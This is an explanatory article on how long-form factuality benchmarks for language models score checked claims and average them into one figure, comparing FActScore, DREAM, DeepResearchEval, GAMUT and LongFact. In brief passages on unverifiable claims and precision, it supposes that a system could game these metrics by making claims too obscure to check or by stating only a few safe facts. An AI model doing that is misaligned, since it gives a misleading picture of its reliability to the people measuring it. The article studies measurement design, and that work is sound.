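# Averaging Per-Task Factuality Scores into One Benchmark Number

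## From checked claims to a benchmark score

A factuality benchmark measures how much of what a language model writes is correct. It consists of a set of prompts, a procedure for checking the answers, and a rule for turning the checks into a number. An answer key is enough for short questions with one right answer, but no key could list everything that a good biography or research report might say. Long answers like these contain dozens of separate statements, some right and some wrong, so benchmarks for them check the statements one at a time and report the share found correct.

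The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the answers. The system under test receives each prompt and writes a response. One prompt together with its answer is a *task*.
2. Extract the *claims*, meaning single factual statements that someone could check. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two.
3. Find evidence on each claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or by searching the web.
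4. Label each claim. A *judge*, sometimes a person but usually another language model, compares the claim with the evidence and assigns a *support label* such as supported or contradicted.
5. Compute a ratio for the task, roughly the supported claims divided by the claims checked. This is the *per-task score*, which runs from 0 to 1.
6. Average the per-task scores over all tasks. The result is the *benchmark score*, the single figure that appears on a leaderboard.

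The last two steps look like bookkeeping, but both involve choices about what to count and how heavily.

### Where the method came from

The best-known early version is a score for biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, started from the observation that even a sentence is too large a unit to call true or false. ChatGPT's sentences carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported material. So they split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and asked of every one whether a chosen knowledge source supports it. For an answer $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

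$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A_y}$$

A model's overall score is the mean of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers; refusals drop out.

Every fact has the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong account of why the person is famous. Min and colleagues list this as an assumption, and they also assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact and that the source contains no contradictions. They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these assumptions hold fairly well in that setting.

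The first measurements covered 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and each of three systems wrote a biography of every person. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of the atomic facts in each biography, and a second group labelled the facts by checking them against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

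At that price nobody could test many models, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic judge, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. With the best variant of the judge for each system, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. Similar totals don't guarantee agreement on individual claims, though. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than the smaller LLaMA model, but most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as "supported". The LLaMA-based judge made more mistakes, but they happened to cancel out, so its score was closer to the human total for two of the three systems.

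The level of the score also depends on which tools extract and judge the facts. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rescored the saved biographies of ten models, using freely downloadable models for both steps. The new scores correlated above 0.99 with the old ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. But GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% under the two original automatic set-ups. Two factuality scores are comparable only if the same extraction method and the same judge produced both.

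AI companies have adopted the procedure for their own testing. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 lists the factual claims in an answer, then checks them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marks each one true, false or unsure. On the FActScore prompts, with browsing enabled for the tested models, OpenAI found errors in 1.0% of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% of those made by o3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of answers, rather than claims, that contain any error, using conversations in which users had reported a factual mistake.

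### How DREAM scores one report

Wikipedia is a reasonable reference for checking biographies, but a poor one for checking the output of deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report, usually with citations. The questions are open-ended, the facts are often recent, and no single reference work covers them. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of writing, reasoning, coverage, citations and factuality, among other things, for such reports. The factuality measure follows the six steps above with some refinements.

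First, a language model picks out the 30 factual claims in the report that matter most to the research question. It receives the current date so it can interpret phrases like "current status". The cap limits the amount of checking, but it leaves the rest of a long report unchecked.

Next, a model writes several neutrally worded queries to search for evidence on each claim. If the report states that inflation dropped to 2%, DREAM searches for something like "current inflation rate" so that contrary evidence has a fair chance of appearing. A search for "inflation dropped to 2%" would tend to return pages that repeat the figure.

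The retrieved pages then go through two separate readings. One extracts passages that confirm the claim, and the other looks specifically for passages that refute it. The judge sees both sets and assigns one of four labels:

- *Supported*: the evidence explicitly confirms the claim.
- *Partially supported*: the evidence confirms some aspects but differs on details, or is mixed.
- *Contradicted*: the evidence clearly refutes the claim.
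- *Unverifiable*: the evidence is too thin or indirect to decide.

The factuality score for task $t$ gives a full point for each supported claim and half a point for each partially supported one. If $s_t$, $p_t$ and $c_t$ are the numbers of supported, partially supported and contradicted claims, the score is

$$F_t = \frac{s_t + 0.5\,p_t}{s_t + p_t + c_t}$$

The formula excludes unverifiable claims. Suppose a report has 30 claims, and the judge finds 18 supported, 6 partially supported, 3 contradicted and 3 unverifiable. The numerator is 18 + 0.5 × 6 = 21 and the denominator is 18 + 6 + 3 = 27, so the score is 21/27, or about 0.78.

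Other benchmarks weight the labels differently. For example, *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores full support by a cited source as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1.

The benchmark score depends on the labels, and claims from research reports are hard to label. *DeepFact* (2026) tested automatic checkers on such claims, with two possible verdicts, supported or unsupported. The best traditional fact-checking pipeline was right 58.5% of the time, not far above a coin flip. General-purpose research agents reached 69.1%, and the paper's own checker 83.4%. The traditional pipelines look for a passage that states the claim more or less outright, but the evidence for a claim in a research report is often scattered across a document. The research agents tended to accept a source as support because it was on the right topic. In a separate test, human reviewers independently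 assessed claims that one of OpenAI's graders had extracted from ChatGPT answers, and they reached the same verdict as the grader in 75% of cases. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did, so the 25% is not simply the grader's error rate.

### Support by a citation and truth

"Supported" can mean that the page cited in the report backs the claim, or that independent evidence does. Many benchmarks for research reports check only the cited page. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used measure of this kind, called FACT. A judge extracts pairs of a statement and the web address cited for it, removes duplicates, fetches each page, and decides whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass.

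Checking claims against their cited sources shows when a report misdescribes a source, but not when it faithfully describes a bad one, and the method can't check claims that have no citation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise both objections in *DeepResearchEval*. Their fact-checker, like DREAM's, searches the web for evidence on both cited and uncited claims.

Ben Avraham and colleagues ran a small experiment to show the gap. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a true claim backed by a reliable source and a false claim backed by a source that did say the same thing. One false claim was that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. Its source was a 2019 study with that finding, but more recent data put the share below 1%. Another was the old rule that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles. The researchers then ran both measures on batches of 15 claims, starting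 with all the true versions and replacing more and more of them with the false ones.

FACT stayed at about 100% even when every claim in the batch was false. DREAM's factuality score fell almost linearly as the share of false claims rose.

The first result was inevitable because the researchers had picked misleading sources that would pass a citation check. It illustrates what citation accuracy measures more than it reveals anything new. The second result is informative, but it is easy to read too much into it. The researchers used only fifteen pairs, and many of the false claims are famous myths (a flat Earth, a staged Moon landing, the unused 90% of the brain) that many websites rebut. They also gave the claims directly to the checkers, so they didn't test whether the checkers could extract them from a report. A wrong figure copied from an obscure table would be much harder to catch, and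 the researchers didn't measure how often DREAM would catch one.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters outside constructed tests. In the FActScore study, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation was little help in judging whether a sentence was supported. Some newer benchmarks include a warning about this in the judge's instructions. The prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) states that web addresses in a report "are not proof of factual support".

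Agreement with independent evidence does not guarantee truth either. DREAM's "supported" label means only that a claim agrees with what a particular search found on a particular day. Min and colleagues likewise say that their score measures support by a given source rather than truth. When they examined 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" facts, they found three annotation mistakes and one case where Wikipedia itself was wrong.

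### From task scores to one figure

Once each task has its score, DREAM's benchmark score is the plain average over the set of tasks $T$:

$$F = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} F_t$$

Each task counts once, however many of its claims received a verdict. This is the *equal-task average*, or macro-average. The main alternative is to pool the claims from all tasks and compute a single ratio.

Ben Avraham and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge of factuality on the 50 English-language tasks of DeepResearch Bench. On a scale of 0 to 100, they report scores of 58.58 for Tongyi Deep Research, 57.64 for Smolagents Open Deep Research and 46.02 for LangChain Open Deep Research. With two other models as judges, the individual scores changed by up to about three points, and the order stayed the same.

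A figure such as 58.58 is an average of 50 task scores, and very different sets of scores can produce the same average. On a benchmark of ten tasks, for example, a system that scored 0.80 on every task would have the same average as one that scored 1.00 on eight tasks and 0 on the other two.

| | Tasks 1 to 8 | Tasks 9 and 10 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.80 each | 0.80 each | 0.80 |
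| System B | 1.00 each | 0 each | 0.80 |

The per-task scores sum to 10 × 0.80 = 8 for A and 8 × 1.00 + 2 × 0 = 8 for B. Dividing each sum by the ten tasks gives both an average of 0.80.

The systems may even have made the same number of errors. If every report has 30 claims, all either supported or contradicted, each system has 240 supported claims and 60 contradicted ones. A has six errors in each report. In two of B's reports every claim is an error, and the other eight have none.

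## The score for one task: what counts and what is left out

Every claim in the example of systems A and B was either supported or contradicted. In real reports, some claims are right except for a date, some are impossible to check, and the answer to the user's question appears among dozens of background details. Benchmark designers have to decide how much each of these counts before they can average anything. Their decisions can change a score by 20 points or more, and sometimes change which system ranks first.

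### Credit for partly supported claims

Suppose two reports have 30 claims each. Report X has 20 supported claims and 10 contradicted ones, and Report Y has 10 supported claims and 20 partially supported ones. DREAM gives half credit for partial support, so X scores 20/30 and Y scores (10 + 0.5 × 20)/30, which are both 0.67. But X contains ten falsehoods, while most of Y is roughly right and wrong in some detail. A reader who wants the gist would be better off with Y. Someone copying figures into a spreadsheet might prefer X, because fewer of its claims contain errors.

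The 1, 0, −1 scale in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* looks stricter because an unsupported claim loses a point. In fact it ranks reports exactly as half credit does. Let a report have $m$ claims, of which $s$ have full support, $p$ partial support and $n$ none. The half-credit score is $h = (s + 0.5p)/m$, and since $s + p + n = m$,

$$2h - 1 = \frac{2s + p - m}{m} = \frac{s - n}{m}$$

The right-hand side is the average on the 1, 0, −1 scale. The minus sign only changes the units, so X and Y tie again, at 0.33. The ranking depends on where each scale places partial support between the other two labels, and both place it halfway.

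Scoring partial support halfway between full support and no support is not a neutral choice. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* gives the average support score and the share of claims with full support for each of four commercial systems. Subtracting the average score from the full-support share gives the share of claims with no support, and the remaining claims have partial support.

| System | Average support score | Full support | Partial support (derived) | No support (derived) |
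|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 0.55 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

If partial support gets no credit, OpenAI ranks first. Qwen leads once partial support counts for more than about 0.2 of a point, and Gemini leads above about 0.75. With full credit for partial support, OpenAI ranks last. These thresholds are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but the four systems clearly fail in different ways. OpenAI's citations tend to support a claim completely or not at all, and Gemini's often support part of it.

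A benchmark can also treat a false statement as worse than a missing one. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, do this in GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. GAMUT starts from the opposite end to DREAM. Instead of extracting claims from the answer, it has a list of what a complete answer should contain, about 15 checks per question, which people have reviewed against web sources. A judge then decides whether the answer meets, partially meets, misses or contradicts each check. With $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ as the counts of those four verdicts, the score is

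$$\frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

Each contradiction subtracts two from the numerator and adds two to the denominator. An answer that meets six of ten checks and omits the other four scores 0.60. If a false statement replaces one of those omissions, the score falls to (6 − 2)/(6 + 3 + 2), or 0.36. If false statements replace all four, it falls to −0.14. The formula therefore ranks a cautious answer above a confident but wrong one, as Chen and colleagues intend.

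Reports X and Y no longer tie under this formula. The table shows their scores under it for comparison, although GAMUT scores a checklist rather than extracted claims.

| Rule | Report X | Report Y |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for full support only | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Half credit for partial support | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, −1 scale | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GAMUT's formula | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The penalty matters in GAMUT's real results too. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52.1% of the checks and Claude Opus 4.8 only 45.3%, but Claude scored higher, 53.1 against 51.8. Claude contradicted 2.6% of the checks and Gemini 5.9%. GAMUT also gives more weight to important checks, which helped Claude, but the penalty alone is enough to put Claude ahead. Applied to the overall percentages without importance weights, the formula gives Claude 45.7 and Gemini 43.5. With half credit and no penalty, Gemini would lead 57.9 to 52.1.

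No measurement supports a score of exactly minus two for a falsehood. The right penalty depends on how people use the answer, and is presumably larger for an error about drug doses than for one about the history of a pastry.

### Claims that the checker could not settle

DREAM leaves unverifiable claims out of the ratio. DeepResearchEval keeps them in, so they count against the system just as false claims do. For the report in the previous section, with 18 supported, 6 partially supported, 3 contradicted and 3 unverifiable claims, the score is 21/27 (0.78) if the unverifiable claims are left out and 21/30 (0.70) if they are kept in.

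DeepResearchEval's published results are detailed enough to show how this choice affects a whole leaderboard. In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave the same 100 research tasks to nine commercial systems and collected 900 reports. A language model wrote the tasks by inventing 50 people with different jobs in ten fields and proposing questions they might ask. Automatic filters removed questions that were too simple or that a model could answer without searching, and seven experts with doctorates reviewed the rest. The fact-checker splits each report into parts, extracts the checkable claims from each part, searches the web and labels each claim right, wrong or unknown. The published score is the number of claims labeled right divided by the number of all claims.

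The table gives the average counts per report. The last column is a recalculation without the unknown claims: right divided by right plus wrong.

| System | Claims | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Published score | Without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.90 | 47.65 | 2.23 | 8.02 | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.99 | 66.65 | 4.16 | 16.18 | 76.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 25.08 | 19.17 | 1.81 | 4.10 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
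| OpenAI | 45.98 | 35.04 | 2.72 | 8.22 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.45 | 27.11 | 3.36 | 6.34 | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| Doubao | 80.75 | 56.12 | 7.43 | 17.20 | 69.5% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4 | 47.16 | 29.15 | 5.44 | 12.57 | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.30 | 34.79 | 6.16 | 16.35 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 61.34 | 36.16 | 9.08 | 16.10 | 58.9% | 79.9% |

Perplexity goes from 58.9% to about 80%, although no verdict changes. Claude passes Grok, and OpenAI passes DeepSeek. The gap between the first and last systems shrinks from 23 points to 16. Qwen's rank is unclear because its three counts add up to 36.81 rather than 37.45. If the missing 0.64 claims per report were wrong, Qwen would drop to 87.1% and fall behind Doubao.

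Most of the movement comes from the number of unknowns. They outnumber wrong claims for every system, by nearly two to one for Perplexity and nearly four to one for Gemini. The checker found only 15% of Perplexity's claims to be wrong, but a reader who sees its score of 58.9% might conclude that about 40% are false.

Neither rule handles unverifiable claims well. Dropping them gives the same score as assuming that they are right as often as the claims the checker could settle, which seems generous because an invented fact often leaves no trace on the web. Counting them as failures gives the same score as assuming that they are all false, which is too harsh on a report that draws on a paywalled journal or a local newspaper. Dropping them also lets a system protect its score by making claims too obscure to check, while counting them as failures means a system does best on subjects that many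 websites cover.

Reporting both extremes would at least show how much is unsettled. Perplexity's share of true claims is 58.9% if every unknown claim is false and 85.2% if every unknown claim is true. For Manus, the range is 82.3% to 96.1%. The two ranges overlap slightly, so even the order of the top and bottom systems depends on an assumption about the unknown claims, though only a very implausible one would reverse it.

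Any such recalculation depends on the checker correctly distinguishing "wrong" from "unknown", which Wang and colleagues didn't test. When they compared the checker with human experts, they first merged the two labels into a single negative one. That is reasonable for their own score, which treats both alike, but it doesn't show how often the checker assigns one label where the other is correct.

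The problem becomes extreme when there is little evidence to check claims against. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, asked six models for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore set and checked the claims against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted stayed in the denominator. The passages supported 14.1% of the best model's claims, whereas ChatGPT had scored 58.3% on the same people in 2023, when human annotators checked the claims. The later models are unlikely to be that much worse. "Not supported" was the most common label for every model, which suggests that the retrieved passages didn't cover much of what the biographies said.

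### Important claims and minor ones

When all claims count equally, a long answer can get the main point wrong and lose little of its score. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph answering each of 6,733 questions and then make two altered copies. One copy left out the most important piece of information, and the other replaced it with something false. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the false copy changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence and nothing else.

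GPT-4o also extracted the claims and labelled each one vital, okay or less important to the question. The table shows the results for the 3,000 questions with a single right answer. Its last row is based on a separate list of facts drawn from source documents and shows how many of the vital ones the answer includes.

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims: share supported (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
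| Vital claims only: share supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital reference facts that the answer includes | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

A wrong answer to the user's question lowers the ordinary score by six points, while leaving the answer out doesn't lower it at all. Most of the six-point drop follows from the number of claims. The original paragraphs contain about 22 claims, so one extra false claim should lower the score by about 1/22, or 4.5 points. Only about four of those claims are vital, so the same error should lower the vital-only score by about 23 points, and the actual drop was 24. In a report with 100 claims, the error would lower the ordinary score by only about one point.

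Limiting the score to vital claims helps much less with open-ended requests such as "tell me a bio". Those answers had about 11 vital claims each, and the vital-only score fell from 82.7% to 75.4% when the key fact was wrong. The key fact in a biography is also harder to identify. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace.

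Two features of the experiment may make the vital-only measures look better than they are. GPT-4o chose both which fact to corrupt and which claims were vital, so the two choices were likely to match. A user might have chosen differently. Also, 45% of the unaltered answers had at least one unsupported vital claim. Some of those claims are probably real errors by GPT-4o, but a test that flags nearly half of the unaltered answers can't by itself distinguish a corrupted answer from a normal one.

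GAMUT uses weights rather than a cut-off. It sorts its checks into three tiers and combines the tier scores with weights of 0.6 for content that a correct answer must have, 0.3 for content that clearly improves it and 0.1 for background. The average question has 5.9 essential checks, 5.8 in the middle tier and 3.5 for background, so one essential check counts about twice as much as one in the middle tier and three and a half times as much as a background check. Because the weights belong to the tiers, a long list of background checks can't outweigh a few essential ones. If a tier is empty, its weight goes to the others.

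Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that an answer with all the essential content and nothing else would get roughly a passing mark. That is a judgment call, and others could reasonably give such an answer 0.8 or 0.5. The ranking hardly depends on the choice here, because models that score well on the essentials usually score well on the background too. Averaging the published tier scores with equal weights lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader, from 58.7 to 53.6. GPT-4o swaps places with Qwen3-VL 235B, and Llama 4 Scout with Qwen3-VL 8B, but the other ten models keep their ranks.

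Jafari and colleagues use a finer scale. They extract a list of reference facts from retrieved documents, and a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them, with adjustable weights, to get an importance $w_k$ for each fact $k$. The weighted score is

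$$\frac{\text{total } w_k \text{ of the facts that the answer covers}}{\text{total } w_k \text{ of all the reference facts}}$$

Suppose a task has four reference facts with importance 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and an answer covers the first two. The answer covers half of the facts but gets a weighted score of 3/4. In the experiments, models were fairly good at including the few most important facts and much worse at covering the whole list.

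The two ratings may overlap more than the formula implies. The instructions to the rating model define relevance as how directly a sentence helps answer the question, and salience as how important the sentence is for answering it, so a model could easily give a sentence the same rating for both.

All of these schemes build a judgment about importance into the benchmark instead of leaving it to the reader. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily from the top-ranked claim to the bottom one, but left them out of their main measures because the method assumes that every claim matters strictly more than the next. They leave open where the weights should come from, and suggest that this may depend on the topic and on what users want. Equal weights also involve a judgment about importance, because they treat the Apache claim and the least interesting detail in the paragraph as equally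 important, which few readers would accept.

### Long reports, short reports and the 30-claim cap

The share of claims that are right, often called *precision*, doesn't measure how much a report says. In DeepResearchEval, DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same published score, 76.4% and 76.6%. But DeepSeek's reports contain about 25 claims each, of which 19 are right, while Gemini's contain about 87, of which 67 are right. When Wang and colleagues had a model grade the same reports for coverage, insight and other qualities, Gemini came first of the nine systems and DeepSeek last.

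A system could exploit this by stating only the few things it is sure of. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy may trade off against the number of claims. Their table offers little support for this, since Gemini makes the most claims and has the second-best score. But a measure can reward brevity whether or not current systems take advantage of it.

One remedy is to publish a count next to the ratio. In DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues report both citation accuracy and the average number of citations per task that support the claims they are attached to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had higher accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (94.0% versus 81.4%) but far fewer supporting citations per task (about 10 versus 111).

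Another remedy is to build the amount into the score. Jerry Wei and colleagues did this in 2024 with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers. Their measure, F1@K, sets a target of $K$ supported claims. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

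$P$ is precision. $R_K$ stands in for *recall*, the share of the content an answer should contain that it does contain. $R_K$ rises with each supported claim until the answer reaches the target, and further claims do not raise it. The last formula is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

The score depends heavily on the choice of $K$. The table applies the formula to the average counts for three of the DeepResearchEval systems, treating unknown claims as unsupported.

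| System | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Manus | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

DeepSeek's short reports score nearly as well as the others when the target is 20 claims, and Gemini overtakes Manus when the target is 100. Jafari and colleagues object that LongFact takes its target from the median number of claims a group of models produced. The number of claims models produce is a poor guide to how many a question needs, and a single paragraph needs fewer than a full report.

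Lists of reference facts, such as GAMUT's and Jafari's, specify what a response should contain, so they don't need a fixed target. They also show whether extra length helps. On 200 LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims per reference fact and covered 44.4% of the facts, with a precision of 28.6%. GPT-4o mini made about five claims per reference fact and covered 42.6%, with a precision of 38.6%. Gemini's additional claims added less than two points of coverage, and its precision was ten points lower.

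DREAM's 30-claim cap is another way to deal with length. It also acts as an importance weighting, giving the 30 most important claims a weight of one and the rest zero. The cap helps because a system can't raise its score by padding a report with easy, true claims unless the model that picks the claims selects them.

Capping the check at 30 claims means that the score covers a much larger share of some reports than of others. For one of three sets of questions, Ben Avraham and colleagues list report lengths from 597 words, for Tongyi Deep Research, to 14,554 words, for Smolagents. Thirty claims would be one for every 20 words of the shorter report, which probably covers nearly everything it says, but one for every 485 words of the longer report. Suppose a long report makes 200 claims, the 30 most important are all correct, and half of the other 170 are false. Its capped score is 1.00, but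 checking every claim would give about 0.58.

DREAM measures completeness separately. An agent searches the web for the essential facts on each task and turns them into yes-or-no questions about the report. On the DeepResearch Bench tasks, Tongyi scored slightly higher than Smolagents on factuality but covered 58.5% of these facts, compared with 74.2% for Smolagents, so ranking the two by factuality alone would favor the less complete system.

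### Reports with nothing to score

A ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero, which happens when a system refuses to answer or makes no factual claims. It can also happen in DREAM when the judge finds every claim unverifiable, because the formula then divides zero by zero. In DeepResearchEval the same report would score 0, because unknown claims stay in the denominator.

When a system's response to a task contains nothing to score, a benchmark can leave the task out of the average, as FActScore does with refusals, or give it a zero. If a system scores 0.90 on five tasks and has nothing to score on five others, its average is 0.90 if those five are left out and 0.45 if they count as zeros. Leaving them out lets a system raise its average by not answering hard questions, while counting them as zeros gives a system that doesn't answer the same score as one whose claims are all false.

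Scores that use only vital claims run into this problem more often. In one example from Wanner and colleagues, deleting the key fact left an answer with no vital claims, so the share of vital claims supported is undefined. Their yes-or-no measure, which flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported, does not flag this one. That probably helps explain why it flagged slightly fewer of the answers with the key fact deleted than of the originals.

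DREAM's citation results use both conventions, undefined and zero. Tongyi cited nothing on two of the three sets of questions. For those sets, Ben Avraham and colleagues mark its citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the sources support, as "N/A" in a chart, and give its overall citation score as 0.00 in a table. These are compatible because the overall score combines faithfulness with the share of claims that have a citation, and that share is zero. But readers can't tell from the table alone whether a system cited badly or never cited.

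The treatment of empty tasks also seems to decide the result for another measure in the same table, the reputation of the cited websites. A judge rates each site from 1 to 10, and Ben Avraham and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale on which any report with at least one citation must score at least 10 out of 100. Smolagents averaged 9.44 on the DeepResearch Bench tasks, which is possible only if reports without citations counted as zeros. Two other judge models gave Smolagents averages of 13.30 and 60.72, while all three gave LangChain's system, which cites regularly, between 84 and 87. The judges evidently rate websites in much the same way, so the Smolagents average most likely jumped from 9 to 61 because they disagreed about which of its reports contained any citations to rate.

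## Weighting tasks, claims and datasets

Leaving a task out of an average gives it a weight of zero, and the remaining tasks need weights too. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and system A gets 9 of its 10 claims right on the easy one and 45 of its 90 claims right on the hard one. Its per-task scores are 0.90 and 0.50, so its equal-task average is 0.70. Its *pooled ratio*, also called the micro-average, is the total number of correct claims divided by the total number of claims, which is 54/100, or 0.54.

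Both figures are weighted means of the same two scores. If task $t$ has score $F_t$ and weight $w_t$, the general formula is

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_t w_t F_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the equal-task average. Setting $w_t$ to $n_t$, the number of claims in the task's denominator, gives the pooled ratio, because $n_t F_t$ is the total credit for the task's claims. Weights can also be set to how often users make each kind of request. If three requests in four resemble the easy task, A's average is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80.

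| Average | Weight of a task | Question it answers | System A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-task | 1 | How accurate is the answer to an average benchmark task? | 0.70 |
| Pooled | Number of claims | How likely is a claim to be right, out of everything the system wrote? | 0.54 |
| Demand-weighted | Share of user requests | How accurate is the answer to an average user request? | 0.80 |

The pooled ratio suits an editor who has to check everything a system writes, because it predicts 46 corrections per 100 claims. One of the other two is more useful to someone who will ask one question and read one answer.

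Established benchmarks weight tasks and claims differently. FActScore and DREAM average over tasks, giving each task equal weight. DeepResearchEval's published scores equal the average number of right claims per report divided by the average number of claims per report. The number of reports cancels out, so this is the same as dividing all right claims by all claims. The equal-task average can't be calculated from these average counts because it depends on each report's score.

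### The covariance between length and accuracy

The gap between the two averages has an exact formula. Let there be $T$ tasks, with mean claim count $\bar n$, equal-task average $\bar F$ and pooled ratio $P$. The covariance of claim count and score is the average product of their deviations from the mean:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(n, F) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (n_t - \bar n)(F_t - \bar F) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t n_t F_t - \bar n \bar F$$

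Now divide both sides by $\bar n$. Since $T\bar n$ is the total number of claims, the first term on the right becomes the pooled ratio, and

$$P - \bar F = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n, F)}{\bar n}$$

For system A, the mean claim count is 50 per task. The easy task has 40 fewer claims than the mean and scores 0.20 above the average, while the hard task has 40 more claims and scores 0.20 below it, so the covariance between claim count and score is −8. Dividing by 50 gives −0.16, which is the claim-weighted score of 0.54 minus the unweighted task average of 0.70.

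Writing the covariance as a correlation $r$ times two standard deviations gives a more practical version:

$$P - \bar F = r \times \frac{\sigma_n}{\bar n} \times \sigma_F$$

The pooled ratio differs substantially from the equal-task average only if the number of claims varies a lot between answers, scores vary a lot between tasks, and claim counts are correlated with scores. For example, if that correlation is −0.3, the standard deviation of claim counts is half their mean, and the standard deviation of scores is 0.2, the pooled ratio is 0.03 lower than the equal-task average.

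There is some reason to expect the share of correct claims to fall as answers get longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore set, changing only the requested length. They checked each claim against Wikipedia, then used Google search to check the ones that failed. The share of claims that passed fell from 94.5% at around 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

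The checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of a sample of claims, so its error rate of about 11% is larger than the four-point drop it might obscure. A constant error rate wouldn't produce a steady decline, but longer biographies probably contain more obscure details. If the checker wrongly rejects true claims more often when they are obscure, part of the decline comes from its errors.

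Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the decline in accuracy. To test whether early mistakes lead to later ones, they planted an error, such as a wrong birth date, in the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue. After the first sentence, 91.2% of the claims were right, compared with 90.8% without the planted error. Having more preceding text did not lower accuracy either. But accuracy fell faster when the model kept writing about one subject than when it wrote about several. They conclude that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has less of it left to use.

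This effect alone makes the averages differ only slightly. If half the biographies in a benchmark had 100 words and half had 500, with five times as many claims in the long ones, the equal-task average would be 92.5% and the pooled ratio 91.2%.

The correlation across the tasks of a real benchmark could also be positive. The experiment compared short and long texts about the same people, whereas a benchmark compares texts about different subjects. If a model writes more about Napoleon than about an obscure chemist because it knows more about Napoleon, its longer biography may well be more accurate. But hard questions often need long answers, which would push the correlation the other way. For research reports, a negative correlation seems more likely, and the two benchmarks described below show one, though this is worth checking each time.

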